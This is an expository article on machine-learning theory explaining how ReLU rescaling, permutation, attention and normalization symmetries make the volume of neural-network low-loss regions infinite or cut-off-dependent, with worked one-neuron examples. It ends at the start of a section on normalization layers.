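# How weight symmetries make the volume of neural network minima infinite or ambiguous, and how it is repaired

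## Low-loss regions, their volume and why it is measured

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to the desired ones. Modern networks usually have more weights than the examples can determine, so many different settings of the weights fit the training data equally well. Only some of these settings also work on new data, or generalize, yet training tends to find ones that do. One long-standing explanation is that the settings that generalize lie in wide regions, where the weights can change without making the fit much worse, while the others lie in narrow regions. Making this explanation precise means comparing the volumes of these regions in a space with one dimension for each weight.

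In most networks, one can change the weights in many ways without changing any output. Some of these changes make low-loss regions extend to infinity, and others produce an enormous number of identical copies of each region. Two infinite volumes have no meaningful ratio, and if the regions are cut off to make their volumes finite, the ratio may depend on how that was done. Several repairs exist, but they don't all rank a given pair of solutions in the same order.

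### The region around a solution

The N weights of a network form a weight vector θ, which is a point in an N-dimensional weight space. The loss L(θ) measures how badly the network with those weights fits the training examples, for instance by its average squared error. The aim of training is to find a minimum of L.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, took their definition of flatness from a 1997 paper by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, for whom a flat minimum was "a large connected region in weight space where the error remains approximately constant". To formalize it, fix a tolerance ε > 0 and take the largest connected set of weight vectors that contains the solution θ and on which every θ' satisfies

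$$L(\theta') < L(\theta) + \varepsilon.$$

This set is the low-loss region, or basin, of θ. Its raw volume is its ordinary N-dimensional volume (Lebesgue measure), which is length for one weight, area for two, and so on. Raw volume has no cut-off and weights all parts of the space equally. Because the set has to be connected, an identical copy of the solution elsewhere in weight space belongs to a separate region unless a low-loss path joins the two.

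Near an ordinary minimum the loss looks like a bowl, and there the link between flatness and volume is easy to compute. Let $h_1, \dots, h_N$ be the curvatures of the bowl along its principal axes (the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian). The low-loss region is then an ellipsoid that reaches a distance $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/h_i}$ along axis i, so its volume is

$$V = c_N \, \frac{(2\varepsilon)^{N/2}}{\sqrt{h_1 h_2 \cdots h_N}},$$

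where $c_N$ is the volume of the unit ball in N dimensions. Dividing one curvature by four doubles one width and hence the volume. A single curvature of zero makes the formula infinite. In a real network the region may still end somewhere along that axis, but the bowl approximation can't tell where.

Volume estimates from real networks usually cover only part of the low-loss region. For example, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) measures how far the weights can move from each solution in 500 random directions before the loss crosses a threshold. This misses any part of the region that a straight line from the solution can't reach without crossing that threshold.

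### Why a larger region might be a better one

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's own argument was about description length. The idea comes from data compression: by the minimum description length principle, as Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple*, put it to use for networks, the best model of some data minimizes the cost of describing the model plus the cost of describing its errors. Suppose a sender has to transmit a network's weights to a receiver who knows only that each weight lies between −8 and 8. If a weight can fall anywhere in an interval of width 1/4 without pushing the loss past the tolerance, the sender need only name one of 64 intervals, which takes 6 bits. If the harmless interval has width 1/2, there are 32 to choose from and 5 bits suffice. For a network with N weights, doubling every interval saves N bits. In general the cost is

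$$\text{bits} = \log_2 \frac{\text{volume of the allowed range}}{\text{volume of the low-loss region}},$$

so of two solutions that fit equally well, the one in the larger region has the shorter description, and a shorter description should mean less fitting of noise. The range from −8 to 8 was an arbitrary choice, but widening it to −16 to 16 adds the same N bits to every solution and leaves the differences alone, provided the regions fit inside the range to begin with.

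In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, which predates the paper Dinh and colleagues quote, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber turned this into a training method. They replaced the full region with an axis-aligned box around the weight vector. Half the box's edge along axis i is $\Delta w_i$, the amount that weight can shift, while all the others shift by theirs, before the error exceeds a tolerable level. The box has volume $2^N \prod_i \Delta w_i$, and the method lowers the training error plus a multiple of $-\sum_i \log \Delta w_i$, which is the bit count up to a constant. On a noisy two-class problem with 200 training points, where the lowest possible misclassification rate is 9.27 per cent, ordinary training ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that minimum in ten runs, and their method ended 0 to 0.25 points above it. This is encouraging but weak evidence about volume,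 since the method also switched off all but one of the hidden neurons, and the smaller network size alone might explain the improvement.

The Bayesian argument reaches the same quantity from probability. Start with a prior, a probability distribution over weight vectors that one fixes before seeing data, with density ρ(θ). If L is the total negative log-likelihood of the training data, Bayes' theorem gives a region R the posterior probability

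$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \propto \int_R \rho(\theta)\, e^{-L(\theta)}\, d\theta.$$

If two regions have the same loss throughout and the same prior density, but one is 1,000 times as large, the integrand is the same constant in both, so the larger region gets 1,000 times the posterior probability. The smaller region would be equally probable if it fit the data better, with a total loss lower by ln 1000, about 6.9. For the bowl-shaped case, the formula in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) has the same square root of a determinant in its denominator as the ellipsoid formula above. This square root is part of the Occam factor, roughly the fraction of the prior's weight space that remains consistent with the data.

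The two arguments use the same calculation in different units. The probability that a weight vector drawn from the prior falls in a region is the region's prior mass. The negative base-2 logarithm of that mass is the number of bits needed to specify the region to a receiver who shares the prior. If the prior is uniform over a finite range, this is the bit count in the description-length argument. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, use this equivalence to interpret one measured number as both a probability and a description length.

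### The volume hypothesis

Neither argument on its own explains why training finds the large regions. Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves the weights downhill on the loss, and nobody has shown that it samples from a Bayesian posterior. Scherlis and Belrose think it probably doesn't in real networks. A conjecture that Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues named the volume hypothesis in 2022 would explain why training finds these regions. Its plain form, given by Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), is that weight vectors that fit the training data and generalize well fill far more of weight space than those that fit the data and generalize badly, so training is more likely to find the ones that generalize well.

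It is disputed. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, report measurements in its favour. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved that random ReLU networks with bounded weights generalize if they fit the data and a much smaller network could explain the same data. Against it, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that in a simplified model random solutions get worse as the network gets wider, though better as it gets deeper. Pakman and colleagues found that gradient descent did better than random sampling, by a margin that generally shrinks with more data.

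These authors define "volume" differently. Pakman and colleagues count all the weight vectors with a given accuracy, wherever they lie, while Fan and colleagues measure one region at a time. Fan and colleagues point out that many small regions can have more total volume than one large region, so a solution in a small region need not count against the hypothesis. Alexander and colleagues define volume as posterior probability, so their definition depends on a prior.

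The volume hypothesis is also distinct from the older claim that flat minima generalize better. Fan and colleagues trained some networks on 60,000 images of handwritten digits and others on only 60, then measured the regions of both using the loss on the 60 images. The networks trained on more data had smaller regions but generalized far better, with about 98 per cent test accuracy against 68. This contradicts "flatter is better" as a general rule, but it is compatible with the volume hypothesis, which would explain why training on 60 images never finds the better networks.

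### Why the numbers are logarithms

A region twice as wide as another in each of N directions is $2^N$ times as large, or about $10^{301}$ times for N = 1,000. A difference in width of only one per cent in each of a million directions multiplies the volume by about $10^{4321}$. Scherlis and Belrose estimated a chance of about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ that weights drawn at random from the starting distribution would reproduce the trained language model Pythia 31M, which has 31 million weights, to within a small tolerance in its outputs.

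Researchers therefore report log volume, which Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, calls entropy, after the corresponding quantity in physics. The difference between two regions' log volumes is the log of their volume ratio, and dividing it by N gives the average log ratio of their widths per direction. Any finite factor common to every region cancels in this difference, however large it is. Taking the logarithm doesn't repair an infinite volume, because the result is still infinite.

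### Symmetries, groups and orbits

Consider a network with one input x and two hidden neurons of the ReLU type, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero:

$$f(x) = v_1 \max(w_1 x, 0) + v_2 \max(w_2 x, 0).$$

Its weight vector has four entries, listed neuron by neuron as $(w_1, v_1;\, w_2, v_2)$. Suppose the weights are (1, 2; −3, 1). The first neuron contributes 2x when x is positive, and the second contributes −3x when x is negative. Swapping the neurons gives (−3, 1; 1, 2), a different point in weight space with the same output for every x. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 gives (10, 0.2; −3, 1), which also has the same output for every x.

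A symmetry is a transformation of the weights that, like these two, leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. Reordering hidden neurons together with their weights is a permutation symmetry. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number is a rescaling symmetry. Symmetries combine: carrying out one after another gives a symmetry again, every symmetry has an inverse that undoes it, and doing nothing counts as one too. A collection closed under these operations is a group. The orbit of a weight vector is the set of all points that the group can reach from it. In the example the orbit consists of every

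$$(a,\, 2/a;\; -3b,\, 1/b) \quad\text{and}\quad (-3b,\, 1/b;\; a,\, 2/a), \qquad a, b > 0,$$

which is a pair of two-dimensional sheets in the four-dimensional weight space.

Each sheet comes from rescaling, which is a continuous symmetry because the factors a and b can be changed gradually. The second sheet exists because of the swap, which is a discrete symmetry with no intermediate steps. Moving from one sheet to the other would take the first neuron's incoming weight through zero, where that neuron outputs zero and the network's output is badly wrong. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) makes the general point that continuous symmetries enlarge minima into connected sets, while discrete symmetries make copies of them.

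Volume depends just as much on how far an orbit extends. A finite set of permutations gives an orbit of finitely many points, which is bounded. Some continuous orbits are bounded too. Zhao and colleagues describe networks whose activation multiplies the whole vector of hidden values by a factor that depends only on the vector's length. The hidden layer of such a network can be rotated freely, and because rotation preserves the overall size of the weights, the orbit stays on a sphere. Rescaling orbits are unbounded because a can be arbitrarily large. The orbits of weights that feed a normalization layer, which standardizes its input and so erases its scale, are also unbounded. Replacing ReLU units with tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs, removes the rescaling symmetry and generally leaves only swaps of neurons and sign flips of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together.

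Dinh and colleagues proved that in ReLU networks the low-loss region around an unbounded orbit has infinite volume. This doesn't follow from the orbit being unbounded, since the region could narrow fast enough along the orbit to keep its volume finite.

### One neuron, two weights

The smallest network with this problem has a single ReLU neuron, f(x) = v max(wx, 0), with w, v and x all positive. The output is then just vwx, so the slope u = vw determines the function completely. The weight space is the positive quarter of a plane, and the weight vectors that give slope u form the hyperbola vw = u:

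| w | v for u = 1 | v for u = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Each hyperbola is one orbit of the rescaling symmetry (w, v) → (aw, v/a), and both of its arms run to infinity, one along each axis.

Suppose the training examples lie exactly on a line of slope u. The mean squared error is $m(vw - u)^2$, where m is the average of x² over the examples. A loss within ε of the minimum then means a slope within $\delta = \sqrt{\varepsilon/m}$ of u, and for δ smaller than u the low-loss region is the band between two neighbouring hyperbolas,

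$$u - \delta < vw < u + \delta.$$

Near a point (w, v), the band is about $2\delta/\sqrt{w^2 + v^2}$ wide. With δ = 0.1 and u = 1, the width is 0.14 at (1, 1) and 0.02 at (10, 0.1), so the same function looks seven times as sharp at the second point. The band keeps getting thinner away from the origin but never ends.

Now keep the inputs and δ the same and compare u = 1 with u = 2. The hyperbola for u = 2 lies further out, and where each hyperbola is closest to the origin, the band for u = 2 is narrower than the band for u = 1 by a factor of √2. This compares the widths at only one point on each curve, but the low-loss region is the whole band. The test case for each way of measuring volume below is the size of the whole band for u = 2 relative to that for u = 1.

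## How rescaling ReLU neurons makes every low-loss region infinite

The band around a one-neuron solution has infinite area, even though it keeps getting thinner as it extends forever. Dinh and colleagues proved the same for much larger ReLU networks, using a single property of the ReLU function.

### From one identity to many symmetries

For every positive number a,

$$\max(az, 0) = a \max(z, 0),$$

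because both sides equal az when z is positive and zero otherwise. Negative factors don't work: with a = −1 and z = 1 the left side is 0 and the right side is −1. Leaky ReLU and maxout units, two common variants, share the property, and so do purely linear layers.

Take a network with one hidden layer and no biases, $f(x) = \max(x\theta_1, 0)\,\theta_2$. The matrix $\theta_1$ holds the $n_1$ weights from the inputs to the hidden neurons, and $\theta_2$ holds the $n_2$ weights from the hidden neurons to the outputs. Multiply $\theta_1$ by a and divide $\theta_2$ by a. The identity brings a out of the maximum, where it cancels:

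$$\max(x \cdot a\theta_1, 0)\,\frac{\theta_2}{a} = a \max(x\theta_1, 0)\,\frac{\theta_2}{a} = f(x).$$

We call this transformation of the weights $T_a$. ReLU acts on each hidden neuron separately, so each neuron j can have its own factor $a_j$, which also multiplies its bias if it has one. For a layer of h neurons, these rescalings form what Zhao and colleagues call the positive scaling group, whose elements are lists of h positive numbers. In a deeper network, every hidden neuron contributes one such number. Fan and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 256 and 128 neurons on handwritten digits. It has 384 of these factors, so a typical weight vector lies on a 384-dimensional sheet of weight vectors that all produce the same outputs.

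Rescaling leaves the outputs alone but usually changes volumes. $T_a$ stretches weight space by a along $n_1$ axes and compresses it by a along the other $n_2$, so it multiplies the volume of any set by

$$a^{\,n_1 - n_2}.$$

For a single neuron with k incoming and m outgoing weights the factor is $a^{k-m}$.

### The theorem and its proof

In Theorem 2, Dinh and colleagues consider a network with one hidden ReLU layer and a minimum θ at which neither $\theta_1$ nor $\theta_2$ is zero. They prove that the low-loss region of θ has infinite raw volume for every tolerance ε > 0.

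The proof starts with a small box B around θ, made up of all weight vectors that differ from θ by less than r in each coordinate. If the loss is continuous, every weight vector close enough to θ has a loss below L(θ) + ε, so B lies inside the low-loss region when r > 0 is small enough. We also choose r smaller than M, the largest absolute value among the entries of $\theta_1$, so that B contains no point with $\theta_1 = 0$. The volume of B is $(2r)^{n_1 + n_2}$, which is positive.

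Applying $T_a$ to the whole box B doesn't change the loss of any point, so the loss is also below the threshold everywhere in the image $T_a(B)$. The image belongs to the same region as B because increasing the factor gradually from 1 to a moves each point to its image along a continuous path of constant loss.

The image of the box B has $a^{n_1 - n_2}$ times the volume of B. This volume grows without bound as $a$ grows if $n_1 > n_2$, or as $a$ shrinks towards zero if $n_1 < n_2$. Every image lies inside the region, so when $n_1$ and $n_2$ differ, the region's volume is infinite.

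If $n_1 = n_2$, every image has the same volume as B, and the proof has to find infinitely many that don't overlap. Within B, the largest absolute entry of the first layer lies between M − r and M + r. Within $T_a(B)$ it lies between a(M − r) and a(M + r). Dinh and colleagues take

$$a = 2\,\frac{M + r}{M - r},$$

which puts the smallest value in the image at 2(M + r), beyond anything in B. Applying $T_a$ again moves the box clear of both earlier copies, and so on. The region therefore contains infinitely many separate boxes of equal volume, and their total is infinite.

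The one-neuron example is the equal case with $n_1 = n_2 = 1$. For u = 1 and δ = 0.1, a square of half-width 0.04 around (1, 1) fits inside the band and has area 0.0064. The construction gives a ≈ 2.17. The next two copies are rectangles around (2.17, 0.46) and (4.69, 0.21). Each is longer and thinner than the one before but has the same area, 0.0064.

Dinh and colleagues point out that a similar proof covers deeper rectified networks. The conclusion does depend on several assumptions:

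- The weight space has no boundary. On a computer it has one, since ordinary 32-bit numbers stop near 3.4 × 10³⁸, but a volume that depends on the number format is hardly better than an infinite one.
- The region includes everything that a low-loss path can reach, however long or winding the path. A ball of fixed radius around the solution obviously has finite volume.
- The loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs. A penalty on large weights breaks the symmetry, and a Gaussian prior keeps the raw loss but changes the measure; both come under "Making the volume finite with weight decay or a prior".
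- Neither layer is zero. Dinh and colleagues exclude zero layers because the network's output would then be constant. This costs little, since the region around such a point also contains nearby points with non-zero layers, and the same construction works from any of them.

None of these conditions depends on generalization, so a network that has memorized random labels has an infinite low-loss region, just like one that generalizes well. Dinh and colleagues conclude that all minima are equally flat by this measure.

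### Cutting the region off

One could try to compare two regions of infinite volume by measuring both inside a large finite box, taking the ratio of their volumes, and letting the box grow. This ratio sometimes converges even though both volumes are infinite.

In the one-neuron example, let w and v run from 0 to R. For a given w, the slopes within δ of u leave v an interval of length 2δ/w. The hyperbola crosses the box from w = u/R to w = R, so the area of the band inside the box is approximately

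$$\int_{u/R}^{R} \frac{2\delta}{w}\,dw = 2\delta \ln \frac{R^2}{u}.$$

For δ = 0.1 and the slopes compared here, this approximation is off by less than 0.001. The area grows without limit, but only logarithmically. *On the geometry of flat minima* (2025) uses almost the same loss, $(x_1 x_2 - 1)^2$, as its simplest example of a low-loss set with infinite volume.

| R | area for u = 1 | area for u = 2 | area for u = 2 relative to u = 1 |
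|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 2.76 | 2.62 | 0.95 |
| 10⁶ | 5.53 | 5.39 | 0.97 |
| 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 35.49 | 35.35 | 0.996 |

At R = 10 the band for u = 1 is 1.18 times as large as the band for u = 2. As R increases, the difference between the two areas stays at 2δ ln 2, or about 0.14, while both areas grow without bound, so their ratio tends to 1. The limit is the same for any two positive slopes, so it can't be used to tell the functions apart. If we instead restrict w to between 1/R and R and leave v free, both areas are exactly 4δ ln R, and the ratio is 1 without taking a limit.

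One might take this agreement as a sign that the ratio is really 1. It doesn't survive a second input. Give the neuron k ≥ 2 inputs, so that w is a vector of k weights and the vector u = vw determines the function, and suppose that low loss again means that vw lies within a distance δ of u. For a given v, the incoming weights must lie in a ball of radius δ/v around u/v, whose volume is $c_k(\delta/v)^k$. Small values of v now dominate. If the length of w can't exceed R, then v can't fall much below |u|/R, and the volume is approximately

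$$\int_{|u|/R}^{\infty} c_k \left(\frac{\delta}{v}\right)^{k} dv = \frac{c_k\,\delta^k}{k-1}\left(\frac{R}{|u|}\right)^{k-1}.$$

This grows as $R^{k-1}$, far faster than a logarithm. For any R, its value for a u of length 1 is $2^{k-1}$ times its value for a u of length 2, or 512 times for ten inputs.

This ratio is stable and looks informative, but it results from the choice of cut-off. If we limit v from below at 1/R instead of limiting w from above, |u| drops out of the formula and the ratio is 1 again. The shape of the limit on w also matters. If each entry of w, rather than its length, can't exceed R, then a vector w along a diagonal can be $\sqrt{k}$ times as long as one along an axis. Two functions whose vectors u have the same length can then differ in volume by a factor of up to $k^{(k-1)/2}$, about 32,000 for ten inputs, only because those vectors point in different directions.

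### Keeping only what is visible in a straight line

Perhaps the problem comes from following the low-loss region too far from θ. A low-loss path can lead to weights of a million, which no training run reaches. A natural way to stay closer is to count a weight vector θ' only if the loss is low along the whole straight segment from θ to θ'. These points form a star-shaped neighbourhood of θ. Fan and colleagues measure neighbourhoods of this kind, and so do Scherlis and Belrose, who define them using the change in the network's outputs instead of the loss.

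In the one-neuron example this works. The band curves, so no straight line stays inside it for long, and the visible part is finite. Fan and colleagues computed its area for u = 1. Extended to other slopes, with s = δ/u, their formula becomes

$$u\left[\,2\sqrt{2s(1+s)} + 2s \ln\frac{1+g}{1-g} - (1-s)\ln\frac{1+p}{1-p}\right], \qquad g = \sqrt{\tfrac{s}{1+s}}, \quad p = \sqrt{\tfrac{2s}{1+s}}.$$

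With δ = 0.1, the area is 0.243 for u = 1 and 0.173 for u = 2, a ratio of 0.71. For small tolerances the area is close to $7.8\,\delta^{3/2}/\sqrt{u}$, so the ratio approaches $1/\sqrt{2}$, which equals the ratio of the bands' widths where they come closest to the origin. This ratio also differs from the one the growing box gives.

Fan and colleagues' main point about the formula is that it doesn't depend on where the solution lies on the hyperbola. The visible area around (3, 1/3) equals the visible area around (1, 1), although the two neighbourhoods look very different. They took this as a sign that the measure may be more robust than others, and left open whether the same holds in higher dimensions.

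The map $T_a$ is linear, so it sends straight segments to straight segments, and it preserves the loss at every point on them. The star-shaped neighbourhood of $T_a(\theta)$ is therefore the image under $T_a$ of the star-shaped neighbourhood of $\theta$, and its volume is $a^{n_1 - n_2}$ times as large. Unless $n_1 = n_2$, as in the two-weight example, the volume depends on $a$, even though $a$ has no effect on the function.

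The dependence is enormous in ordinary networks. With 784 inputs (one for each pixel of a small image), 100 hidden neurons, 10 outputs and no biases, $n_1$ is 78,400 and $n_2$ is 1,000. Doubling the first layer and halving the second multiplies the visible volume by

$$2^{77{,}400} \approx 10^{23{,}300}.$$

Making the neighbourhood nearly twice as wide in each of its 79,400 directions would give the same result. Doubling the incoming weights of a single hidden neuron and halving its outgoing ones changes the volume by a factor of $2^{774}$, or about $10^{233}$, without affecting the network's outputs. Finite volumes that change this much under rescaling can't rank two networks, unless something fixes the balance between the layers or the volumes differ by more than rescaling could plausibly explain.

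Fan and colleagues rely partly on large differences and partly on a correction called filter normalization, which scales each random perturbation by the size of the layer or filter it perturbs. When $T_a$ doubles the first layer, it also doubles the perturbations of that layer, so the relative distance to the edge of the region stays the same and the doubling doesn't change the measured volume. This volume is in units of the weights' own sizes. If those units are the sizes of whole layers, rescaling neurons by different factors can still change the volume. Without the correction, they saw the same qualitative trends on handwritten digits, with more scatter between runs, but the exponent in their power law relating the radius of a region to the amount of training data changed from −0.18 to −0.09. The ordering of their solutions therefore seems reliable, but how fast the regions shrink with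 more data evidently depends on the units.

Measuring along straight lines doesn't guarantee a finite volume either. Scherlis and Belrose found real neighbourhoods that extend to infinity in a straight line, for instance along weights attached to pixels that are always blank. This problem is unrelated to rescaling and is covered with other flat directions in "Redundant neurons and other flat directions that differ from network to network".

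### Why curvature has the same problem

Many studies never measure a region at all and estimate its volume from the curvature at the solution, using the ellipsoid formula. To see what rescaling does to the curvature, differentiate the equation $L(\theta_1, \theta_2) = L(a\theta_1, \theta_2/a)$ twice. The Hessian H then satisfies

$$H(T_a\theta) = D\,H(\theta)\,D, \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} a^{-1} I_{n_1} & 0 \\ 0 & a\, I_{n_2} \end{pmatrix},$$

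where $I_n$ is the identity matrix of size n. Curvatures within the first layer shrink by a factor of a², those within the second layer grow by a², and the mixed terms between the two layers stay as they are. This is what one would expect: stretching a valley makes it flatter.

For the one-neuron loss $m(vw - u)^2$, the matrix at a minimum is

$$H = 2m \begin{pmatrix} v^2 & vw \\ vw & w^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

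with eigenvalues 0 and $2m(w^2 + v^2)$. The zero belongs to the direction along the hyperbola, where the loss doesn't change. A ReLU network without a weight penalty generally has at least one such zero for each hidden neuron, so the ellipsoid formula, taken literally, gives an infinite volume at every minimum.

The usual way around this is to leave out the zero eigenvalues. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026), for example, replaces the determinant in the formula with the pseudo-determinant, the product of the non-zero eigenvalues, and describes the result as the volume modulo the flat symmetry directions. The estimate is then finite, but it still depends on the point where it is computed. For one neuron the pseudo-determinant is $2m(w^2 + v^2)$, which equals $4m$ at (1, 1) and about $200m$ at (10, 0.1). The estimated size is proportional to one over the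 square root of this, so it is about seven times smaller at (10, 0.1), matching the difference in the band's width between the two points.

Dinh and colleagues used the transformation rule to prove that, for any minimum with a non-zero H and any chosen bound, there is an equivalent minimum whose largest curvature exceeds that bound. Looking at more eigenvalues than the largest doesn't help much. In a deeper network whose H has r non-zero eigenvalues and whose smallest layer has $n_{\min}$ weights, rescaling can push at least $r - n_{\min}$ of those eigenvalues above any bound at once, which may be most of them if the network has many layers.

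Rescaling can make a solution arbitrarily sharp but not arbitrarily flat. In the example, $w^2 + v^2$ can be as large as one likes but can't fall below $2u$, the value it takes when $w = v$.

Some curvature measures cancel the rescaling by including the weights. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) takes the curvature with respect to a neuron's incoming weights and multiplies it by those weights on both sides. For one neuron the result is $w \cdot 2mv^2 \cdot w = 2mu^2$, which is the same everywhere on the hyperbola. It is a property of the function, but it is no longer a volume. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) note in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization* that measures which multiply a whole layer's curvature by the layer's squared norm can still change when its neurons are rescaled by different factors.

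### Attention layers

Networks that contain no ReLU neurons can have even larger continuous symmetries. The attention layers of transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are the most important case. An attention head compares tokens (pieces of text, each represented by a vector of d numbers) by turning one token into a short vector called a query and another into a short vector called a key, and taking the dot product of the two. If x and y are the two tokens, as row vectors, the score is

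$$x\, W_Q W_K^{\top} y^{\top},$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are matrices with d rows and $d_h$ columns. Only the product $W_Q W_K^{\top}$ matters. Take any invertible $d_h \times d_h$ matrix A, replace $W_Q$ with $W_Q A$ and $W_K$ with $W_K (A^{-1})^{\top}$, and A cancels against its inverse. The matrices that produce the head's output, known as value and output matrices, can absorb another invertible matrix in the same way. As Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, recall from earlier work, these matrices and reorderings of the heads account for all the symmetries of a standard attention layer, except on a set of weight vectors with zero volume.

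A ReLU neuron contributes one continuous direction of symmetry, while an attention head with $d_h = 64$ contributes 64² = 4,096 for the queries and keys and as many again for the values and outputs. The query-key symmetry preserves volume, unlike rescaling in most ReLU layers. Multiplying each of the d rows of $W_Q$ by A scales volume by $|\det A|^d$, and applying the inverse to the d rows of $W_K$ cancels this exactly, so the volume visible along straight lines doesn't depend on A. The full region still has infinite volume, because choosing A = aI, which multiplies all the queries by a and divides all the keys by a, gives the equal case in the proof of Theorem 2, with infinitely many separate boxes of the same size.

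The way a model keeps track of word order affects how much of this symmetry remains. The original transformer adds a vector to each token that depends on its position, and since this alters only the inputs, Tran and colleagues find the symmetry unchanged. Most recent language models use rotary position embeddings instead. These group the $d_h$ coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotate every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. A rotation matrix R, which depends on the distance between the two tokens, then stands between the query and key matrices:

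$$x\, W_Q\, R\, W_K^{\top} y^{\top}.$$

A now has to move past R before it can cancel, so it must commute with R at every distance. If each pair rotates at a different rate, the only invertible matrices that commute with R are those that rotate each pair by some angle and scale it by some positive factor. This leaves two free parameters per pair, so the query-key symmetry of a head with $d_h = 64$ shrinks from 4,096 dimensions to 64, as *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also derives. If several pairs rotate at the same rate, more of the symmetry survives. The value and output matrices keep their full symmetry because no rotation is applied between them.

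Reducing the dimensions from 4,096 to 64 does not make the region finite, because each pair can still have any positive scale and one unbounded direction is enough for the proof.

Many language models also use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) notes that all the queries in a group must then transform together with the shared key. With g query heads per key head, the volume changes no longer cancel, because A acts on g query matrices and its inverse acts on only one key matrix. The volume therefore changes by a factor of $|\det A|^{d(g-1)}$. For d = 4,096, $d_h$ = 128 and g = 4, doubling the queries and halving the shared key changes the volume by a factor of about $10^{473{,}000}$ for one group of heads in one layer.

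Constraining the weights can bound the orbit. Guerrero (2026), in *Directions That Don't Drift*, trains attention layers whose query and key matrices have orthonormal columns. In general, the only matrices A that preserve this constraint are rotations and reflections, which can't make the weights arbitrarily large. The constraint changes the model as well as the volume measurement, because it restricts which functions the layer can represent.

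### What later work accepts and what it disputes

Dinh and colleagues were more careful in their conclusion than in their title. They acknowledged that solutions which generalize well tend to be flatter in experiments, and concluded that the rule "cannot be applied as is without further context". Few later authors dispute the mathematics of rescaling. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026), for example, accepts it and defines flatness after dividing out the symmetry, which is covered in "Dividing out the symmetries and choosing one representative per function".

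Dinh and colleagues also showed that changing the coordinates of weight space with an arbitrary invertible function can make sharp minima flat and flat ones sharp. *On the curvature of the loss landscape* (2023) objects that one should judge flatness within each coordinate system, not carry a flatness value from one system to another. This is a reasonable reply to the argument about coordinates, but it doesn't apply to rescaling. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) lie in the same weight space, with one set of coordinates and one notion of distance, and the low-loss region has different widths at the two points.

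Other papers change how distance is measured. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) shows that the determinant of H no longer depends on the coordinates if one combines it with a metric (a rule for measuring lengths) that transforms along with them. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) answers Dinh and colleagues by measuring lengths with the Fisher information, roughly how much a small step in the weights changes the network's predictions. But as Dinh and colleagues had already pointed out, a step along an orbit changes no predictions, so its length is zero. In the one-neuron example every region then has zero area, and area still can't be used to compare regions.

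Whether rescaling matters in practice depends partly on whether training ever produces badly unbalanced weights. Zhang and colleagues rescaled networks during training and found that flatness jumped to an extreme value, then quickly returned to a typical one as training continued. This suggests that networks trained by the same method for long enough are roughly comparable, even though rescaling could in principle change their flatness. It gives weaker support for comparing networks trained by different methods. The same experiments found that flatness tracked generalization markedly less well with Adam and Entropy-SGD, two variants of the usual training method.

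Under the transformation rule, rescaling can sharpen a solution without limit but can flatten it only so far, so the most direct defence of flatness compares solutions by the flattest version of each. Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, did this for networks with one hidden layer, measuring sharpness by the sum of the eigenvalues of H. In their setting, the inputs are Gaussian, the correct outputs depend on only a few directions in the input, there are as many training examples as input dimensions, and there are at least as many neurons as examples. They identified a class of solutions that fit the training data perfectly but generalize badly. For ReLU networks with n training examples, even the flattest versions of these solutions are at least about $\sqrt{n}$ times as sharp as the flattest perfect fit. They also proved that, when there is little label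 noise and the network can approximate the target well, every perfect fit whose sharpness is within a constant factor of the minimum generalizes.

In the one-neuron example, this means comparing the hyperbolas at w = v, where the sharpness is 4mu. The sharpness is therefore 4m for u = 1 and 8m for u = 2, which gives the same width ratio of 0.71 as before. This again compares the regions at only one point each.

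It is uncertain how far the result extends beyond Vardhan and colleagues' setting. They cite two earlier constructions in which the flattest solutions generalize badly, and both restrict inputs to a few discrete values. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes another way that flat solutions can generalize badly. In high dimensions, a ReLU neuron can easily be active on only a few training points, so it can have very large weights and still add little to the overall curvature. As a result, the number of examples that a merely flat solution needs to generalize well grows exponentially with the input dimension in the worst case. Solutions with small weights avoid this exponential growth.

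## Networks with normalization layers: cones, and measuring on the sphere

Rescaling a ReLU neuron preserves the network's outputs only because the outgoing weights shrink by the same factor as the incoming weights grow. With a normalization layer, one can multiply the weights in front of it by any positive number, change nothing else, and get the same outputs. Low-loss regions therefore have infinite volume again, but their shape is much simpler, and one can cut them off so that the ratios of their volumes don't depend on the size of the cut-off.

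### Which weights lose their scale

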